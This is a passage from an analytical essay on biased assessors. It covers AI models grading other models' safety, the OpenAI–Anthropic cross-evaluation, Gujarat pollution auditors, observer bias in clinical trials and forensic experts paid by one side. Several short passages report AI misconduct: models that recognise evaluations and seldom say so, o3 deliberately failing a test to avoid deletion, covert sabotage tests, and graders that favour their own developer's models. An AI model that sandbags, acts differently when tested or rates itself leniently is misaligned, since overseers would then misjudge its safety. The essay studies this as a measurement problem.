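where $p_{\text{own}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of those disputed answers that the original grader and its replacement call safe. If $q$ were 20%, the two-point shift for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean that the Claude grader called disputed answers safe 10 points more often than DeepSeek's model did. A developer that relied on the Claude grader alone would get no such protection from the other votes.

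Shang and colleagues report no statistically detectable bias and conclude that a two-point shift couldn't explain their main result, a gap of 12.9 points between the closest frontier and ordinary open-weight models. That conclusion is fair for their ranking, but a release decision can depend on a smaller difference. If a company required a safe rate of 75% (an invented threshold), Claude Opus 4.6 would pass with the original panel and fail after the swap.

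### A stricter grader would produce the same signs

The four plus signs could arise without self-preference. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is slightly stricter than the graders it replaced, the safe rate will fall regardless of which model wrote the answers. In the formula, swapping graders changes both $L_g$ and $S_g$, and the published differences combine the two changes.

Separating self-preference from a general difference in leniency between the graders requires the same swap on models that neither grader's developer made. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Shang and colleagues place in their frontier group, would be a suitable control. If replacing the Claude grader lowered GLM-5.1's safe rate by 1.7 points, self-preference would account for only 0.3 points of the two-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. If GLM-5.1's rate rose by half a point instead, the estimate of self-preference would be 2.5 points.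 The study doesn't report such a control, so its data are compatible with either case.

The tested models could also serve as controls for one another, for example by replacing the Claude grader when the panel judges GPT-5.4. A DeepSeek model would be a poor control because it would have the same developer as the replacement grader. A control should also be about as safe as the model it is compared with, since strict and lenient graders differ mainly on borderline answers, and a very safe model gives few of those.

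### Grids of graders and models

In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each wrote 1,000 messages in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Models from the same three companies then graded all 3,000 messages for psychological safety on a scale from 0 to 5, so the design includes its own controls.

Google's Gemini gave its own messages an average score of 4.14, while GPT and Claude gave them an average of 3.16. The paper reports the difference as a self-preference premium of 0.99 (the averages are rounded). GPT and Claude each scored their own messages 0.12 lower than the other graders did, and the paper concludes that only Gemini favoured its own messages.

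But Gemini was lenient with everyone. It gave an average score of 4.56, while GPT gave 4.05 and Claude gave 3.67. One can work out from these published averages how each grader scored the other developers' messages, again relative to the other two graders.

| Grader | Own messages | Other developers' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| GPT | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
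| Claude | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

Claude shows the largest self-preference after adjustment for general leniency. It graded harshly overall, but was much less harsh with its own messages. The raw premium did not show this because Claude's strictness and self-preference nearly cancelled out.

These corrected figures may also overstate how much the models favour their own messages. Messages from the OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 4.4 out of 5, so a lenient grader has little room to raise their scores. Gemini's messages averaged about 3.5, which leaves more room, and that difference alone could account for Gemini's +0.4. Claude's +0.8 partly reflects its harsh grading of Gemini's gentle style, which it scored at 2.68, and that isn't quite the same as favouring its own style.

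These grades may have a more serious problem than self-preference. In one conversation, a user was at immediate risk of self-harm, and the assistant replied warmly but didn't direct the user to help. Gemini gave the reply full marks for crisis handling. Anthropic's model wrote the reply, so a shared developer can't explain Gemini's leniency. Keeman and Keeman have a stake in such findings because their paper introduces their own grader. Their human reference is a single psychologist who helped design the test.

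*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models miss unsafe answers when grading their own. Human experts labelled 800 difficult cases collected from four models, and each model graded its own answers. The models' rate of missed unsafe answers was at least 11.4% higher than that of the paper's own system, in which four models debate before reaching a verdict.

The comparison doesn't isolate self-preference, because the debating system is simply a better grader. It was right in 97.4% of the cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written none of the answers, was right in 87.5%. A fairer comparison sets each model against the other single graders on the same answers:

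| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy when it graded itself | Average accuracy of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| Grok-3 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 84.8% |

Two models did worse on their own answers and two did slightly better, so the results don't show a general tendency. Grok-3's shortfall disappears after adjusting for its lower overall accuracy, but GPT-5's doesn't. Both false alarms and missed dangers lower accuracy, so GPT-5's result alone doesn't show that it was too lenient with its own answers.

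### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models and on their own. Each relaxed some of its external safety filters so the other could test the underlying models. This resembles a crossed design, in which every assessor examines every developer's models. A full two-by-two table would hold four average safety scores. The scores here are invented, with a neutral grader added below.

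| Grader | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 | 76 |
| OpenAI | 70 | 74 |
| Neutral | 73 | 74 |

Each company rates its own models four points above its rival's. Subtracting one gap from the other removes both the graders' general leniency and the real difference between the models:

$$(80-76)-(70-74)=8$$

In the formula, the 8 points are the sum of Anthropic's self-preference and OpenAI's. Dividing the sum requires the neutral grader's scores, because the two companies' scores would fit a split of 8 and 0 as well as one of 4 and 4. The neutral grader puts Anthropic's models one point below OpenAI's, while Anthropic's grader puts them four points above, so Anthropic's self-preference is 5 points and OpenAI's is the remaining 3.

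The real exercise doesn't provide such a table, because the companies ran different tests and their graders never scored the same answers. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used one Claude model to invent situations and play the user in long conversations, and another to score them. OpenAI (2025) used fixed sets of prompts, such as attempts to extract a hidden password. Both companies warned against exact comparisons. They could still fill in the table with little extra work by exchanging their stored answers and having both graders score all of them.

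The published findings show little sign of favouritism. Anthropic's team found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, though it was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped with clearly harmful requests. A favourable rating of a rival's model can still be lower than the model deserves, and the companies shared their results with each other before publishing, which may have softened the wording.

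OpenAI found a grading error that favoured its own models. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised forms and had an automatic grader score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read many of the answers attributed most of the gap to grading errors. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. For example, when a prompt asked how a landlord could conceal discrimination against tenants, the grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which explained lawful ways to screen tenants. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

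Whoever designs the tests can also give one side an advantage. Anthropic's main test software suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using its tools in about 6% of conversations. In tests of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded more often and so looked more dangerous, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to software that handicapped OpenAI's models. OpenAI had developed some of its hostile prompts by attacking its own models, which made those tests harder for them than for Claude. A two-by-two table would count all of these effects as self-preference. Exchanging stored answers would remove most of these effects, since both graders would then score the same behaviour.

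In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that its own models had made the ratings, and there was no second grader. If those models overrate Claude's contribution, the error is on the cautious side, and if they underrate it, the error is permissive. A constant bias couldn't explain such a large rise, but a change in the grading model could contribute to it. Anthropic could check the ratings by having another developer's open-weight model grade a sample of the same work on Anthropic's own computers, so that no confidential records would leave the company.

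### What blinding the grader leaves unsolved

Claude didn't see which model it was grading in Anthropic's half of the exercise, except in rare cases where a model named itself. That prevents a grader from reacting to a label, but the text can still reveal the developer. Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's models used the word "consciousness" about a quarter as often as the Claude models. OpenAI's models also made more errors with Anthropic's tools, which was another clue. Researchers can test the blinding by asking the grader to guess who developed each model. If it guesses right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

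However, a grader can show self-preference without recognising the source of an answer, because it may favour a way of answering that its training made familiar. Hiding the names wouldn't have helped Claude Opus 4 with the landlord question, because the grader reacted to the form of the answer. Researchers could use a neutral model to rewrite every answer in the same style before grading, but the rewrite might drop a warning or a dangerous detail, and then the grader would be judging a different answer.

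Blinding the grader also doesn't stop the tested model from recognising a test and behaving differently. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases.

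Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, as it did in an example O'Brien gives. Researchers gave o3 a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. A model would look safer than it is if it did this on a test of dangerous knowledge, or if it behaved better than usual on a test of conduct.

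No comparison of graders can detect this, because all of them read the same transcript. Suppose a model acts unsafely 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The unsafe rate in testing will be

$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 10\%=3.6\%$$

Perfect graders from any two developers would both report 3.6%, so their paired difference would be zero even though the true rate is almost three times as high. Finding the gap between the reported and true rates requires evidence from outside the test, such as a sample of the model's ordinary work scored by the same graders under the same rules.

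## Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat more accurate. The auditors were third parties, but the factories they audited chose and paid them. The researchers sent independent teams, unannounced, to repeat measurements the auditors had recently taken, then compared the two sets of readings. AI assessments usually lack this kind of outside evidence.

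Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 for plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate.

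Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the readings. A lenient auditor could also expect more business, because a plant that disliked its report could hire somebody else.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

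- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the typical cost and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

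To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, divided the difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the repeat readings, and averaged the results. An auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another equally too high could therefore score as perfectly accurate, so the scheme rewarded auditors more for being unbiased than for being precise.

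At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers chose these plants partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so the results may not hold exactly for every plant in the state.

### Readings just under the limit

The pattern was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% as above it. In the repeat readings, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

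These percentages correspond to 74 plants, of which the auditors found 5 in violation and the colleges found 44. Even if the colleges had cleared all five of the auditors' violators, the auditors would have been more lenient in 44 disagreements and stricter in 5. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least this lenient is less than one in 200 million if disagreements are equally likely in either direction, although plants that share an auditor aren't fully independent.

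The original readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings did not. Two honest causes of such a cluster would have affected both sets of readings: plants may spend only as much on filters as they need to comply, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants can just meet.

Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even an honest auditor could therefore have measured less pollution than a surprise visit would find. This probably explains little of the gap, because plants under the new system also knew the dates, yet their auditors reported many more violations.

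Auditors also overstated some plants' pollution. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because measuring and documenting a very low reading costs more than writing down a figure just under the limit. The readings reported just under the limit therefore included some that were too high as well as some that were too low, so their number alone doesn't measure the bias.

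Across all eight pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 84.5% of readings as compliant, compared with 55.7% in the repeats. The researchers describe the gap of about 29 points as the share of audits that falsely reported compliance, but it is actually false passes minus false failures. This makes it a good measure of bias. Pollution varies from day to day, so honest audits would sometimes disagree with the repeats, but those disagreements would largely cancel out. The figures also imply that at least 65% of the readings that the colleges found in violation had passed the audit.

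The average paired difference was −0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, a difference of that size would be about 62 milligrams per litre, or about twice the legal limit of 30.

### How to test for a heap

Most AI assessments have no repeat readings, so a test that needs only the reports would be useful. The *caliper test* counts the readings in two narrow bands of equal width, one just below the limit and one just above. If nobody is steering the readings, 148 should be about as common as 152, and a reading in either band should be equally likely to be above or below the limit.

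Suppose a set of reports contains 16 readings between 145 and 150 and four between 150 and 155. The probability of four or fewer above the limit is

$$p=\frac{1+20+190+1140+4845}{2^{20}}=\frac{6196}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.006$$

This is the coin-toss arithmetic of the sign test, applied to readings on either side of a limit instead of to paired differences.

The result depends on the true distribution being nearly flat across the two bands. If 60% of honest readings would fall in the lower band because lower readings are more common, the p-value rises to 0.051. Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer readings. The readings must also be independent, and the analyst must choose the width of the bands before looking at the data. If auditors round to the nearest ten and a reading of exactly 150 counts as compliant, honest rounding will also produce a cluster of readings at the limit.

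A density test can allow for a sloping distribution. The analyst fits one smooth curve to the readings below the limit and another to those above it, then checks whether the curves meet at the limit. In the example, their heights there might be about 3.2 and 0.8 readings per milligram, a fourfold drop. Estimating a curve's height at its endpoint is difficult and usually takes hundreds of readings.

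Either test can detect a heap but not its cause. Duflo and colleagues had a stronger method because the repeat readings showed what the distribution should have looked like. They also divided the scale into 40 narrow bins and compared audits under the two systems. Under the new system, far fewer readings fell just below the limit and more fell just above it.

An AI developer would rarely have enough models for a caliper test. If its danger scores were spread evenly from 20 to 80, with a release threshold of 50 and bands from 45 to 50 and from 50 to 55, only one model in six would fall in either band. As with the sign test, a significant result requires at least five scores in the bands, and 23 give an 80% chance of detecting a bias that puts three in four of them on one side of the threshold. The developer would need about 30 models to get five such scores and about 138 to get 23.

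Many thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, also aren't numerical, so the caliper test can't be applied to them. Where they are numerical, the developer may change the threshold or the test from one model to the next. If it publishes scores only for models that passed, the caliper test will find more scores just below the threshold than just above it, whether or not anyone steered the results. Scores might also cluster below the threshold because a developer honestly stopped training a model as it neared the threshold, just as a plant might buy only the filters it needs to meet a pollution limit.

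### The same firms under two systems

The new system removed most of the bias. The table compares audits with repeat readings under each system at the end of the second year.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average paired difference, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeats | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess of readings in the band just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
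| Dust readings in that band, audits | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that band, repeats | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still leaned towards compliance, but much less. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, which let the researchers check whether the improvement arose only because more honest firms had joined the new one. Within the same firm, compliant readings were 18 percentage points less common under the new system. The same comparison for paired differences gave an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. That estimate is less certain (p = 0.12) than the overall improvement of 0.21, which was significant at the 1% level.

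The firms therefore knew how to measure accurately, and did so when their incentives changed. Being outsiders hadn't been enough to make them neutral, because under the old system they depended on the plants for their next contract. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator choose the auditors of AI companies or that a central fund pay them. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier AI companies.

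### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four reforms contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Testing them separately would have meant splitting 473 plants into smaller groups, and the researchers judged the sample too small for that. They also doubted that some of the reforms would work alone. For example, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor if a central pool paid the fee but auditors weren't randomly assigned. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing results.

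The best evidence about a single reform is for the accuracy bonus, which started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling through 2009. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The bonus is a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, and the estimate depends on how they modelled the earlier decline. Other things also changed at the same time, including the number of firms auditing plants under the new system, which rose from 18 to 27. Some of the jump could have come from the new firms.

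The evidence that the repeat readings improved accuracy is weaker. Under the old system, audit firms became more accurate after a plant they audited had received a surprise visit, perhaps because they realised that more might follow. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Higher income alone probably does not explain the overall improvement, because a firm working under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing.

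An AI developer that adopted only one of these reforms might not get the results in the table. Paying evaluators from a central fund would do little to make them independent if the developer still chose its evaluator and could drop one whose findings it disliked.

### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction in air and water pollution at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was only 0.05 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

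A few very dirty plants strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely significant. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties mainly for extreme polluters. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of the board's responses when an inspection found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from an accurate report, and they made the largest cuts.

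In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report. The estimated fall in emissions was smaller among the plants that did file, which suggests that especially dirty plants tended to avoid the audits under the old system. A study of the filed reports alone would have missed those plants, just as a list of released AI models leaves out those that a developer held back.

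### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee and software matches auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade if the people who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors.

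India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. Reports differ on how plants will get an auditor. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random selection, while Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can also hire auditors themselves. The rules bar auditors with financial ties to a plant, but Mongabay India notes that they don't address the conflict of interest created by who pays the auditor. The National Productivity Council, which is under the commerce ministry, will certify auditors and monitor their work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*.

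Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Gujarat experiment, but a reform in Italy provides related evidence on random assignment. Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their own towns' finances. In 2011 Italy began assigning these auditors by random draw instead, with towns switching at different times. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the change improved towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments, especially where the risk of an auditor being beholden to the mayor had been highest. Her study did not measure the accuracy of the audits.

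She also found larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and getting an expert auditor. The same problem could arise with AI evaluators chosen at random, since some would be poor at elicitation.

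## Blinded re-assessment in clinical trials and forensic psychology

The repeat readings in Gujarat showed that the auditors leaned towards reporting compliance, but not which of their circumstances caused it. To isolate one possible cause, a study can have two assessors score the same case from the same evidence, but tell only one of them a fact that might sway the score. If the assessors are otherwise alike, any systematic difference between their scores must come from knowing that fact.

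Some clinical trials contain such pairs. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control group, which gets the usual treatment or a placebo. An assessor then rates how each patient is doing, which takes judgement for conditions such as a healing wound or a panic disorder. A blinded assessor does this without knowing which treatment the patient had, unlike an unblinded one.

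### Unblinded assessors saw more benefit

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, searched for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They found 21 with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the odds ratio from the unblinded verdicts by the one from the blinded verdicts. A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw more benefit.

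The average ratio was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose a blinded assessor finds treatment failure in 50% of the control patients and 40% of the treated patients. An unblinded assessor with the average bias, who agreed about the control group, would report failure in about 30% of the treated patients.

In the median trial, changing the verdicts on only 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. Where the researchers could compare verdicts patient by patient, the two assessors agreed on 78% of the patients in the median trial, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that an assessor is neutral.

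Estimates from individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of the 21 trials, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.039 in a sign test if the other six all leaned the other way. In one trial, which compared a pill for an eye infection with an intravenous version of the same drug, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the intravenous version, which was the control. Because the bias varies from trial to trial with the assessors' hopes, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor.

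*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) is a second review, covering scores instead of verdicts. It included 24 trials, of which 16 had enough data to pool. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations when measured by blinded assessors and 0.23 higher when measured by unblinded assessors, an exaggeration of 68%, though the 95% interval runs from 14% to 230%. The two reviews share at least one trial, so they aren't fully independent.

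The unblinded scores were more favourable to the new treatment in ten of the 16 trials and less favourable in three. In the other three, the difference was zero to two decimal places. The one-sided p-value is 0.046 if those ties are dropped and 0.23 if they are counted against the hypothesis. The pooled estimate is better evidence than either p-value because it uses the sizes of the differences.

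In ten of the 16 trials, the two assessors also used different procedures. In a trial of wrinkle fillers, for example, the doctor who gave the treatment examined the patient's face, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. The average gap was 0.30 standard deviations in those ten trials and 0.09 in the six where the procedures matched, and the interval for the six includes zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that procedure mattered, but six trials are too few to settle the question, and some of the 68% may come from differences in procedure rather than from the lack of blinding.

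The wrinkle trial had the largest gap, 1.10 standard deviations, even though independent raters normally agree closely on the scale it used. Training assessors until they agree makes their scores more consistent, but those scores can still all be biased in the same direction.

Comparisons between separate trials, some with blinded assessors and some without, give weaker evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four such studies and found no average difference (a ratio of 1.01), but those studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, which leave little room for an assessor's bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates between-trial comparisons as low-certainty evidence. It rates the evidence on yes-or-no outcomes from trials with both kinds of assessor as moderate-certainty.

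In the 2012 review, unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Because a trial compares the two groups, the distortion came mainly from the unblinded assessors' extra generosity towards treated patients.

### When a doctor and a panel disagree about a tumour

Cancer trials often measure how long patients live before their disease progresses, which usually means their tumours have grown by at least 20% in total diameter or a new one has appeared. The treating doctor, called the investigator, judges progression as the scans come in. In many trials, a central panel of radiologists who don't know which treatment each patient received also judges the scans.

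In 17.7% of the 20,908 cases in *Setting the standard*, which covers 39 trials, the investigator and the review panel disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed. The disagreement rate ranged from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer.

Honest readers can disagree because they measure different tumours. *Discrepancies of assessments in a RECIST 1.1 phase II clinical trial* re-examined a lung cancer trial in which investigators measured an average of 2.9 tumours per patient and the panel measured 3.4. Suppose a patient has tumours of 30, 20 and 15 millimetres, and each grows by 4 millimetres. A reader who measures the two largest sees their combined size grow from 50 to 58 millimetres, or 16%, and reports no progression. A reader who skips the largest because its edge is blurred, and measures the other two, sees growth from 35 to 43 millimetres, or 23%, and reports progression.

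The investigator also knows the patient's symptoms, which the panel often doesn't. Once an investigator declares progression, the patient may change treatment and have no more trial scans, so the panel never learns whether the tumour would have passed 20% a month later.

To look for bias, statisticians count the direction of the disagreements separately in each group, or "arm", of the trial. Let $b$ be the number of patients whose disease progressed according to the investigator alone, and $c$ the number according to the panel alone. Where both saw progression, let $a_s$ be the number with the same date, $a_e$ the number where the investigator's date was earlier and $a_l$ the number where it was later. The early discrepancy rate is the share of the investigator's progressions that came too early by the panel's reading:

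$$\text{EDR}=\frac{b+a_e}{a_s+a_e+a_l+b}$$

The late discrepancy rate is the share of all disagreements in which the investigator was late or missed the progression:

$$\text{LDR}=\frac{c+a_l}{b+c+a_e+a_l}$$

An invented trial with 100 patients in each arm shows how they work.

| Patients | New drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Both see progression, same date ($a_s$) | 30 | 40 |
| Both, investigator earlier ($a_e$) | 2 | 8 |
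| Both, investigator later ($a_l$) | 8 | 5 |
| Investigator only ($b$) | 4 | 7 |
| Panel only ($c$) | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 46 | 36 |
| Early discrepancy rate | 6/44 = 14% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Late discrepancy rate | 18/24 = 75% | 9/24 = 38% |

Each arm has 24 disagreements, so a simple disagreement rate would show no difference between them. But the investigators tended to record progression later than the panel in patients on the new drug and earlier in the control group. They counted 44 progressions on the drug and 60 in the control group, while the panel counted 50 and 57, so the drug looks much better by the investigators' counts. Chance alone would produce a gap between the late rates at least this wide, in either direction, about 2% of the time. If the control arm's pattern had appeared in both arms, the investigators would have recorded progression early in both, and the comparison between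 drug and control would have changed little.

*Setting the standard* also reports a disagreement rate of 17.6% in double-blind trials, where investigators don't know who is getting the drug, and 17.8% in open-label trials, where they do. Knowing the treatment evidently doesn't add many disagreements, but it could still change their direction, as in the invented trial.

In ICON6, a trial of a drug for ovarian cancer, the investigators declared progression more readily than the central review panel. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, the panel removed eight progressions and added one in one arm, and removed 13 and added two in the other. The investigators had therefore declared progression in 21 of the 24 disagreements, a clear lean (McNemar's test on these counts gives a two-sided p ≈ 0.0003). But the lean was nearly the same in both arms,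 and the evidence that the drug delayed progression remained very strong after the central review.

Central review made even less difference in INTEGRATE, a trial of a drug for stomach and oesophageal cancer. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that the investigators and the central panel disagreed about eight of 147 patients. Disease progressed in the drug group at 0.39 times the rate in the placebo group by the investigators' dates, and at 0.40 times by the panel's. Both trials were double-blind, so the investigators had little reason to favour either group. The results are therefore only weak evidence that assessments are unbiased in trials where the doctors know who is getting the drug.

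A developer compares a model's danger score with a fixed threshold, not with a control group, so nothing cancels a bias that applies to every model. The closest medical equivalent is a trial in which every patient gets the new drug and the researchers compare a preset figure with the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Daniele, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Main factors associated with variability in the assessment*, write that investigators overestimate this share compared with central panels. An equal overestimate in a control group would offset much of the error, but these trials have no control group, so the full error affects the result, as it would for an AI model judged against a release threshold.

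### The same files for two employers

A doctor who knows which treatment a patient received may hope that it works, and an expert witness knows who is paying. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether knowing who is paying changes an expert's scores. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files, and deceived them about who wanted the assessments.

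The experts first had two days of training on two standard instruments. When they returned some weeks later, each spent about 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), he made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at future work. The experts then scored what they thought were their own cases, but they all had the same files, and only four guessed the truth.

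The Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. It has a maximum of 40 points and requires evaluators to judge traits such as superficial charm, while the Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The table gives the effect sizes that *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports for the experiment. An effect size of 1 would mean that the two sides' average scores were one standard deviation apart. The last column converts these figures into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

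| Instrument | Effect size | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The Static-99R differences are harder to distinguish from chance. Short describes them as not statistically significant, while RSOL Wisconsin reports a significant difference in one of the four cases.

Even the largest of these leans would be hard to find in a developer's record, because a sign test on twelve pairs would usually miss it. Murrie and colleagues could detect it because about 50 experts on each side scored the same file, whereas an AI model usually gets one in-house assessment.

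Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores averaging about three points higher than defence experts' scores in the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Normal measurement error should produce a gap that large in less than 3% of pairs.

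That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance. The 3% figure is based on the assumption that experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, and these experts didn't. In one case, scores on the prosecution side alone ranged from about 12 to 35. A three-point gap with an effect size of 0.7 implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points within each side. With that much spread, the prosecution's expert would score more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs with no allegiance effect, and in about 31% with a three-point effect. On these figures, allegiance roughly doubled the frequency of such gaps, and ordinary disagreement explains the rest.

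The experiment also had no group working for a neutral party such as a court. It therefore shows that the two sides' scores moved apart, but not whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The same uncertainty arises when a developer and an outside assessor disagree.

Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts can't explain the result. In real cases, that choice and the experts' own preferences also matter. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. AI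 developers' staff also choose their employer, so some may have been optimistic about its models before they saw any results, and hiding a model's name doesn't change opinions an assessor already holds.

### Checklists and reminders

The smaller effect on the Static-99R suggests that fixed scoring rules reduce bias. But experts still have to choose a comparison group and a reoffending rate to quote when they explain what the score means. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 109 experts in which these choices differed according to the side the experts usually worked for.

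In safety tests too, software can count solved tasks without any judgement, but people decide how to describe the total. For example, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and its private "just below two" described nearly the same estimate.

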